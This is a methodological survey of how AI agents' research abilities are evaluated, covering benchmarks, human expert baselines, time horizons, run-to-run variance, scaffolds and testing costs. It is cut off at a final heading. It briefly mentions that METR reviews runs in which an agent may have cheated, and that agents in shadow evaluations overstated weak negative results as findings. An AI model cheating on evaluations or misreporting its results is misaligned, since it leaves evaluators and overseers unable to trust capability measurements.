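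In 2024, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours for a problem, but the experts did better when both had longer. An agent can try many small changes while a person is still reading the code, though the agents of that time gained less than the experts did from extra hours.

That result is now out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents have since beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed measure of success, including training small language models. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. Leading models would probably succeed at problems like RE-Bench's, so such problems are no longer much use for ruling out a dangerous ability.

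### Competitions, published papers and working code

OpenAI's MLE-bench avoids the cost of recruiting experts by using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. It scores an AI agent by each competition's own measure and compares the result with the scores of the people on the original leaderboard. But a Kaggle organiser has already chosen the question, prepared the data and decided what counts as success, which in research can be much of the work. People also discuss old competitions online, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the winning methods.

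In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, an agent must reproduce the results of a published paper by writing the code itself. A rubric breaks each paper into many small requirements, and the agent earns credit for those it meets. An agent could meet most of them and still fail at the most important experiment. OpenAI also had doctoral researchers attempt some of the papers, and they scored higher than the model OpenAI compared them with in 2025. An easier test, CORE-Bench, supplies the original code and data.

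In both reproduction tests, the agent has to reach a known result. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), agents instead have to improve on published work. In each of 48 tasks, an agent receives a paper, its code, data and main result, and has to beat that result. The score is the percentage improvement, or zero if there is none.

This scoring rule needs no reference solution, but it can give similar gains very different scores on different tasks. In one task the published model is already 93.94% accurate, so halving its errors would raise accuracy to 96.97%, an improvement of only about 3%. Another task is scored by the size of a forecast's errors, so halving them counts as a 50% improvement. Average scores therefore depend heavily on which measure each paper used. They also depend on a few tasks. The five tasks with the most improvement accounted for between 58% and 98% of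 the total, depending on the model and scaffold.

The success rate, the share of runs that beat the published result by any margin, is easier to interpret. A very small gain may still be luck, because retraining the same model often gives a slightly different score. Moukpe and colleagues tested two models from 2025, each with an ordinary scaffold adapted from RE-Bench and with a scaffold that explores several solutions and returns to the promising ones. Each combination of model and scaffold had 24 hours per task, split into two or four runs.

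| Model and scaffold | Four 6-hour runs | Two 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, search | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, search | 30.2% | 19.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks clearly better than GPT-5 with the ordinary scaffold, but GPT-5 succeeds more than twice as often as Claude with the search scaffold and 12-hour runs. An evaluator who had tried only one scaffold could have misranked the two models or concluded that GPT-5 was nearly incapable of this work.

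The results also show that evaluators can overestimate the benefit of repeated attempts if they treat the attempts as independent. If every six-hour run by GPT-5 with the search scaffold had an independent 33.9% chance of success, four runs would solve a task at least once about 81% of the time (1 − 0.661⁴). The actual figure was 62.5%. Some tasks were easy for the model and others were too hard for it, and more attempts at the hard ones would have helped little.

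*InnovatorBench* covers more of the research process. Its 20 tasks include collecting and filtering training data and designing the reward that a model learns from. The agent still has to deliver something that runs, so the evaluator can measure how well it works.

### What developers test themselves

Outside evaluators rely on developers' own collections of tests. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview. METR had ten working days of access to the model and ran only a few tests itself. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, called Sunlight, asks an agent to do open-ended research and write a report.

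METR (2026) found that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, based mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told METR. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

The 212 benchmarks give an outside evaluator a much broader view than it could produce in ten days, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly and did not leave out unfavorable ones. METR's own speedrun result is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on that trust.

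### Grading research that has no answer key

Automatic scoring is inexpensive, repeatable and objective, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can't do some parts of research by improving a score. These include choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start again.

Whether an evaluator needs to test those abilities depends on the threshold. An agent could probably meet OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement by doing engineering that a person has planned. It would also have to do the planning to meet the Critical threshold, which requires fully automating research.

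Some developers have tested AI systems on whole research projects by submitting the resulting papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. The company Sakana submitted three papers from its AI Scientist-v2 system to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence of research ability, because reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

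Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit and full web access, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

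They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the human authors'. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

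The authors knew that an AI model had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the scores were so low. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions with a different scaffold. But two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The method is hard to expand because each new case needs an unpublished paper and several days of its authors' time.

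### Measuring research taste

A cheaper option is to test one decision at a time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The answer key is based on experienced researchers' preferences, which is risky if the researchers disagree. Their estimated agreement was only 53% at first.

Baig and colleagues improved the key in several steps. Researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, which sometimes revealed that one of them had misread a proposal, and then revised their scores. Keeping only the revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limiting how often a proposal could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

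Anthropic's Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, the best result of any model. On a scale where guessing (50%) scores 0 and the human estimate (77%) scores 1, its score is about 0.37. The margin of error on the 60% is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the true score on this scale could be close to 0 or above 0.7. The test gives reasonable evidence that models trail people, but it is too small to rank the models.

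The filtering also removes close decisions, which probably take up more of a research leader's time than choices where one option is plainly better. Because a model wrote all the proposals, the test can't measure whether models would recognise an unusually good human idea.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger set for *SoundnessBench* by reconstructing 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a major AI conference and labelling them with the reviewers' existing soundness scores. A set of that size greatly reduces the margin of error, but conference reviewing is inconsistent, so the labels are too. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to trade the number of judgments against their reliability.

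### METR's judgment tasks

METR also added tasks that need judgment to its tests of public models. It wanted to know how far progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work that it can't. There is good reason to expect a gap, because developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can tell whether the model succeeded. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also extended METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete.

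In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing evaluations is a good task for METR to use because it is research work that METR's own staff do, so they can tell whether a design would be worth using. The philosophy task tests whether a model can judge an argument when no experiment can settle the question. Researchers face the same problem when they have to decide what a result means.

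The models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". This can be consistent with the finding that no design was useful, if METR's bar is lower than its standard for a test its staff would run. Such ratings are hard to turn into a forecast because nobody knows how much improvement separates one rating from the next. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

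### What the tests leave out

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company, grouped them into six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, and it acknowledges that the list may have gaps, but an evaluator could use the list to see which parts of the work no test covers. Epoch AI has also built a test called InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) sums up its early evidence on that question as "No".

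Most tests, including the shadow evaluations, give the agent its research question. In the shadow evaluations, the human authors had already found a question worth months of work. TASTE comes closer to testing how well a model chooses a research direction, but the model only compares two written proposals. A researcher must first think of the options, and may not learn for a year whether the choice was good.

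These tests also mostly leave out slow experiments. For DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues discarded any project that would take more than 24 hours to train, and no run lasted more than 12 hours. They also dropped code that testers could not get working within about 20 minutes, so the agents never faced some of the worst obstacles in real research code. Of about 380 candidate projects, 48 remained.

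Short experiments favour agents because they allow trial and error. In a 12-hour run, an agent could complete 72 ten-minute experiments in sequence, but only four three-hour ones. With only four attempts, choosing the right experiments and noticing mistakes before starting matter much more. A large training run that takes weeks may allow only one attempt. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days but rushed through their early exploration in a few hours, which suggests that a longer time limit alone will not make an agent plan for slow work.

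Data from inside the companies suggest that these omissions matter. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by comparing how long a task, measured in human working time, models can complete with 80% success. Benchmarks implied a length 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's.

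Those ratios are rough, because Naam had no direct measurements and derived the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the true gap were a tenth as large, an evaluator who used a benchmark result to judge performance on everyday research would overestimate the length of task a model can handle by a factor of three or four.

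## Recruiting human experts and reading their scores

Testers have to find suitable people and time them before they can say that a task takes an expert eight hours, and they need those people's scores before they can claim that a model has outperformed experts. Whom they hire, how they pay them and which attempts they count can change the result by more than the difference between one leading model and the next.

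METR has published much of its procedure for HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), its collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined 97 HCAST tasks, lasting from one minute to 30 hours, with RE-Bench's seven research problems and 66 software tasks that take people a few seconds. People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. METR used these times to express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

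### Choosing and hiring people

Testers first have to decide whose ability they want to measure. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who led the work on HCAST, said that timing random people would not give very useful results, because they wouldn't normally do such tasks. METR looked for people who might plausibly do each task at work.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with this approach. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but the equation is harder in the sense that fewer people can solve it. Rein replied that METR wanted to leave out this kind of difficulty because models already answer questions that very few people can, yet still fail at longer, more ordinary jobs.

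The time a human takes to complete a task therefore shows how much work it involves, but is a poor guide to how rare the necessary skill is. Testers in biology and hacking need to know both, because a model that replaces a scarce specialist removes a bigger obstacle for an attacker than one that saves the same number of hours for a technician whose skills are common.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at leading AI developers, would have been faster. Some contractors also lacked the expertise for a task they attempted. A short trial task from the same field might have revealed this before METR paid them for a long one.

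### Matching the conditions

The contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

RE-Bench instead let people use AI tools. Their average score then became the pass mark for agents. Kwa and colleagues note that the tools may have raised that score, which would make the agents look less capable than they are.

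A comparison can be unfair even when the instructions are identical, because people need time to read them. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might contain as little as two and a half minutes of work. For tasks that take seconds, METR timed its own staff with a web page that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions.

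### Paying for speed or quality

To measure how long a task takes, testers can set a target and pay people to reach it quickly. METR did this for HCAST, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. If testers want to know how well people can do in a fixed time, they should pay for quality instead. On RE-Bench, people were told to get the best score they could in eight hours.

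Paying contractors for speed can make their failures hard to interpret. A contractor struggling with an HCAST task could often expect to earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. Others may have stopped because they were bored or interrupted. Testers therefore need to record how long each failed attempt lasted and why it ended, so they can distinguish people who were unable to do the task from people who stopped for other reasons.

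METR combined the times of successful attempts at each task using the geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Using ordinary averages would raise METR's human times by about 25%. Either figure can hide large differences between people, so testers should report the spread of times as well.

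### Why human times can be too long or too short

METR's contractors had never seen the code they were working on. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real problems from one of METR's software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes and submitted work that still needed changes.

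Lack of context therefore lengthens human times, which makes models look more capable. If those ratios hold more widely, a task that takes a contractor two hours could take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. Five problems from one project are too few to establish a general ratio, but the results are consistent with METR's advice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelance contractor.

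Whether an outsider's time is a reasonable comparison depends on the danger being tested. It is reasonable for an agent that breaks into a company's network, because the agent usually doesn't know the network either. But in automated AI research, the agent would replace people who know their own code well and can work on it faster than an outsider. Outsiders' times therefore exaggerate how much of those people's work the agent could do.

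Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR's times for HCAST come from 286 successful attempts out of about 460, and on the longer tasks people often succeeded less than half the time. Suppose four people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Two finish, in four and six hours, and two are still working at the limit. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.9 hours. Even if the other two had finished just after the limit, the mean for all four would be 6.3 hours. Dropping the failures makes the task look shorter than it is and a model that completes it look weaker.

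METR dropped the failed attempts because it wanted to exclude failures unrelated to the task's difficulty, and because it had too few attempts per task to estimate how people's chance of success grew with time. Rein mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical research, as an alternative. It can include someone who worked for three hours without finishing, even though nobody knows when that person would have finished. But it usually assumes that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how much longer they would have needed, which is wrong if they stopped because they were stuck.

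In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data published in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Human times may also be too short for the hardest tasks if the strongest people tend to attempt them. Suppose an average professional would need 16 hours for a task, but the only person who tries it works twice as fast. METR would record it as an eight-hour task, and a model that completed it would get credit for eight hours of human work instead of 16. This can happen even if testers assign tasks at random, because the strongest people are most likely to finish a hard task and METR counts only those who finish.

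This bias would affect the newest models most, since their results depend largely on the hardest tasks, so it would make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for it and has asked METR for the necessary data.

### Long tasks that nobody has timed

METR has no measured human times for most of its longest tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than in the smaller set, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

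Shorter tasks have better data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. Across the whole set, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks because it had no measured times or did not consider them valid, for instance when too few people had succeeded.

The estimators had some evidence, including the times for similar tasks and the length of informal trial runs, but estimates can still be consistently too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, includes estimates of how long each repair should take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates on the easiest repairs, probably in part because they were less familiar with the code.

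Errors in METR's estimates for long tasks will partly cancel out if some estimates are too high and others too low. But if most are too high, the strongest models will look better than they are, because weaker models rarely complete those tasks. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that such an error could distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the guessed human completion times as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours literally. Measurement has probably become harder since then because, according to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set.

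### How much the errors matter

ErnestScribbler also calculated that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as people differ from one another, models' time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The table shows roughly how this and the other adjustments would change Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which was 320 minutes on METR's January set.

| Treatment of the human times | Approximate horizon for Opus 4.5 |
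|---|---|
| METR's method | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Ordinary averages of successful times | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Failed attempts included | 6 hours 50 minutes to 7 hours 50 minutes |
| All times 2.3 times too long | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| All times 2.3 times too short | 12 hours 15 minutes |

The last two rows test how sensitive the result is, and there is no evidence that METR's times are all wrong by that much. But some of the differences could change a safety decision. If a developer required stronger safeguards at a ten-hour horizon, Opus 4.5 would be well below the threshold by METR's method and above it in the last row.

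Random errors matter much less, because they differ from task to task and mostly average out. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around models' horizons by only 14%. Estimates of how fast models are improving are also fairly secure, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts all the models' horizons together and leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though those versions could not include the possible bias from stronger people attempting harder tasks.

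### What it would cost to time people on longer tasks

Few long tasks have measured human times, mainly because the measurements are expensive. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours, they would work 3,200 hours in total, more than everyone in the original study spent on all its tasks. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, their wages would be $480,000. Specialists who charge $300 an hour would cost $960,000. Neither figure includes paying people to design the tasks or check the results.

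This calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only half did, testers would need about four attempts at each task to get two usable times, and the total could approach 6,400 hours. If each task took a full working month, or about 167 hours, two attempts at each of 50 tasks would require 16,700 hours, which is more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

Two attempts also give only a rough estimate of how long any single task takes. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the average of two is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8, and the average of four by about 1.5. Since random errors mostly cancel across tasks, testers with a fixed budget will often learn more by timing two people on each of many tasks than by timing many people on a few tasks.

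Testers could spend less by estimating the times for all 50 tasks and then measuring ten of them, chosen at random. Two attempts at each would take 640 hours. If people took 30% longer than estimated on those ten tasks, testers could raise the other estimates accordingly. Ten tasks would give only a rough correction, but they could reveal that the estimates were consistently much too low or too high. Random selection matters because testers who measured only the tasks for which they could easily find contractors might learn little about the more specialised ones.

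Time is also a constraint. Each 32-hour attempt takes a contractor at least four working days, and testers may have to wait for suitable people. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a new model could easily appear before a large timing project is finished.

### What "better than experts" can mean

An expert score may come from people working outside their specialty. Suppose a virologist answers 80% of questions correctly in her own field and 30% in the rest of biology. If a fifth of the test concerns her field, her overall score will be 40%. A model that scores 50% on every topic beats her on the test, even though she scores far higher in her own field. To avoid this, testers can give specialists only questions from their own fields and compare their scores with the model's on the same questions.

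The contractors may also have had little reason to keep trying. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for them by the method they used for models. They expected about eight hours, because they had paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3, which they also tested, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, because many of the contractors' failures seemed to result from the way METR paid them. If so, the comparison doesn't show that o3 had overtaken professional engineers in 2025.

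The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a similar comparison, using METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the contractors were. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The comparison has merit because people often failed METR's long tasks, so a model could outperform them with a success rate below 50%. But it also treats a contractor who gave up on a task to earn more elsewhere as an expert who could not do it. The result can also be unstable, because success rates fall with task length for both people and models. If they fall at similar rates, a small improvement in the model can greatly change the length at which it stops outperforming people.

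"Expert" can also refer to a hypothetical person. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model to estimate how long tasks would take a typical AI researcher without AI help. METR mostly timed contractors, and those who worked on RE-Bench could use AI. Both projects report horizons in hours of human work, but the hours are not directly comparable.

A model that beats the average expert may still trail the best ones. If five specialists score 20%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 60%, a model that scores 50% beats their average of 38% and four of the five people. The average is a suitable comparison if testers want to know whether a novice could get help as good as an ordinary specialist's. If they are concerned about a well-funded group, they should compare the model with the best specialist or with several specialists working together, since such a group could probably hire them.

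Many reports omit the details about the people and the test conditions that readers need to tell these cases apart. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests of how well models answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. In the other 48, readers cannot tell whether people scored badly because the questions were hard or because time was short. These tests don't concern dangerous abilities, but the same omissions would make an expert comparison in biology or hacking just as hard to interpret.

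*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

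Developers' reports have fallen short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard's full list of recommended details. All three included some of the details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

A claim about expert scores should name the people, the conditions and the measure. "The model outscored nine of twelve virologists on questions from their own fields, with the same two-hour limit and web access" is much more useful than "the model outperforms experts". A careful report of a two-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would say, "We expect the model to complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take experienced contractors two hours, counting only successful attempts by contractors who had never seen the code before."

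## Running the trials: cost, variation between runs and small samples

A model can answer a few thousand multiple-choice questions overnight, and its score will barely change if it answers them again. A score of 70% on the 3,668 public questions of WMDP has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is the typical gap between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Agentic tests rarely have more than a few hundred tasks, a single run can last hours, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. Their scores are therefore less precise and cost far more to obtain.

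### From first access to a final score

To measure a model's time horizon, METR's staff first set up access and learn how the model behaves. For an open model, they must find a company that hosts it reliably and keeps no copy of the data, because some of METR's tasks are private. They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The main test uses a separate, larger set, because adjusting the scaffold on the test tasks would make the score overstate how well the model does on new ones.

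METR runs each test task six times independently and limits the time and tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) for each run. The 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Staff then check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any run in which the agent may have cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

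Much of this is engineering work, which testers can share. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. They wrote software that spreads the runs across hundreds of virtual machines and finishes them in hours. They used it to make 21,730 runs, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000.

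That is less than $2 a run on average, but testing one model cost anywhere from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Their benchmarks covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but not hacking, where attempts can be much longer. AISI's *HiBayES*, an account of the institute's statistical methods, puts the cost of solving one task in some agentic tests at hundreds of dollars. At $200 a run, METR's 1,000 runs would cost $200,000.

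### More tasks or more runs

On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the runs would change the score only on the tasks with mixed results, but a different selection of tasks could easily include more that GPT-5 always solves or more that it always fails.

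Testers can separate these two sources of uncertainty. For *T* tasks with *R* runs each, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = (between-task variance / *T*) + (within-task variance / (*T* × *R*))

Between-task variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one task to another, and within-task variance measures how much the outcome differs between runs of the same task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task that it passed in some runs and failed in others, the between-task variance would be about 0.17 and the within-task variance about 0.08. The table uses 0.15 and 0.08.

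| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.8 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 points |

Doubling the number of tasks reduces the standard error more than running each task ten times, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 50 tasks would leave a standard error of 5.5 points.

METR still has good reason to repeat its runs, because designing a new task and paying people to attempt it costs much more than another run. For a fixed budget, the most precise result comes from setting

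*R* = √((within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

With the variances in the table, running each task six times is best if a new task costs about 70 times as much as a run. Repeated runs also show whether a model solves a task reliably or only occasionally, which matters when testers want to know what an attacker could do with several tries.

Repeating each task can reduce the variance more on other tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. The within-task variance is then twice the between-task variance, so repetition can remove up to two-thirds of the total, compared with about a third for the variances in the table.

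Repetition is also more useful for comparing two models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. More of the remaining variation then comes from chance within each question, which repetition reduces. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

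These calculations treat the tasks as unrelated, but testers often write several around the same practice network or piece of software. A model that misunderstands the network may fail all of them. If 50 tasks came in ten families of five, and the model's chances of success on tasks in the same family had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for single runs would rise from 6.8 points to 10.3. The test would be about as precise as one with 22 unrelated tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage. METR accounts for task families in its uncertainty estimates. When nobody has recorded which items belong together, testers could group prompts by similarity, as Llewellyn and Gray propose in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*.

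### How much repeated runs differ

Most published agent scores come from one run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how reliable such scores are. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, using two scaffolds and two settings for randomness. They repeated the full set ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. Chance alone produced a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of the ten scores, depending on the combination.

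The scores typically varied by about 1.5 points from one pass through the set to the next. On a set of 50 similar tasks, which is about the size of many tests of dangerous abilities, the variation would be √10 times as large, or nearly 5 points.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it should always choose the likeliest next token, did not eliminate variation between runs. Small differences in how computers perform and group calculations still led to different choices. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested. One model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's advice not to use temperature to reduce noise.

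Longer tasks give runs more opportunities to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, found the most variation between runs on complicated tasks involving several applications. On one task, two models had the same best score, but one could not repeat it.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts, which matters for safety. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The higher figure is the better guide for an attacker who can recognise a working attack and discard the failures, while the lower one is more relevant if a single failure would expose the attacker.

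### Scaffolds and computers

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can change its score more than chance does. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which lists results on a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% with the benchmark's own scaffold and 65.8% with Google's. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 66% with either, so it appears worse than Gemini 3 Pro only when both use the benchmark's scaffold.

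General-purpose scaffolds make it easier to compare results across benchmarks but often bring out less of a model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold designed for the task beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. Testing one web-browsing agent cost $1,577 and testing another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffolds alone may not explain the gap in cost.

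A better scaffold can greatly reduce the number of tokens a test needs. The UK AI Security Institute improved a scaffold for its hacking tasks until it reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised scaffold needed. A token budget is therefore a poor guide to how thorough a test was unless the tester also describes the scaffold.

METR measured the effect of the testing platform when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On the same tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. But only three tasks showed a significant difference, and on the expanded set of tasks the two platforms gave almost the same horizons for all three models METR tried. METR attributes most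 of the changes in its January 2026 estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model attempted the same tasks with six different allowances of memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any run that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of technical errors. Without limits, only 0.5% failed this way, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

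Extra resources mostly prevented crashes up to about three times the recommended allowance. Beyond that point, they made the tasks easier. On one statistical task, for example, some models began by installing a large collection of software, which worked only if they had plenty of memory, while others wrote a compact program that needed much less. Anthropic advises testers to let each run exceed its guaranteed allowance up to a firm limit, and to be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer errors and timeouts than the previous version.

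Technical failures are a particular problem when a test is meant to rule out a capability, because a model whose software crashed did not have a fair chance to pass. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The agents would have failed some of these tasks anyway, but a tester can't tell how many without reading the records or repeating the runs. Tasks that look impossible may also be broken. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) included repairs to 28 tasks, and afterwards none of the benchmark's tasks remained unsolved.

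Leaving out tasks that are hard to run also makes a score less certain. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored between 67% and 71% on the full set.

### What ten attempts can show

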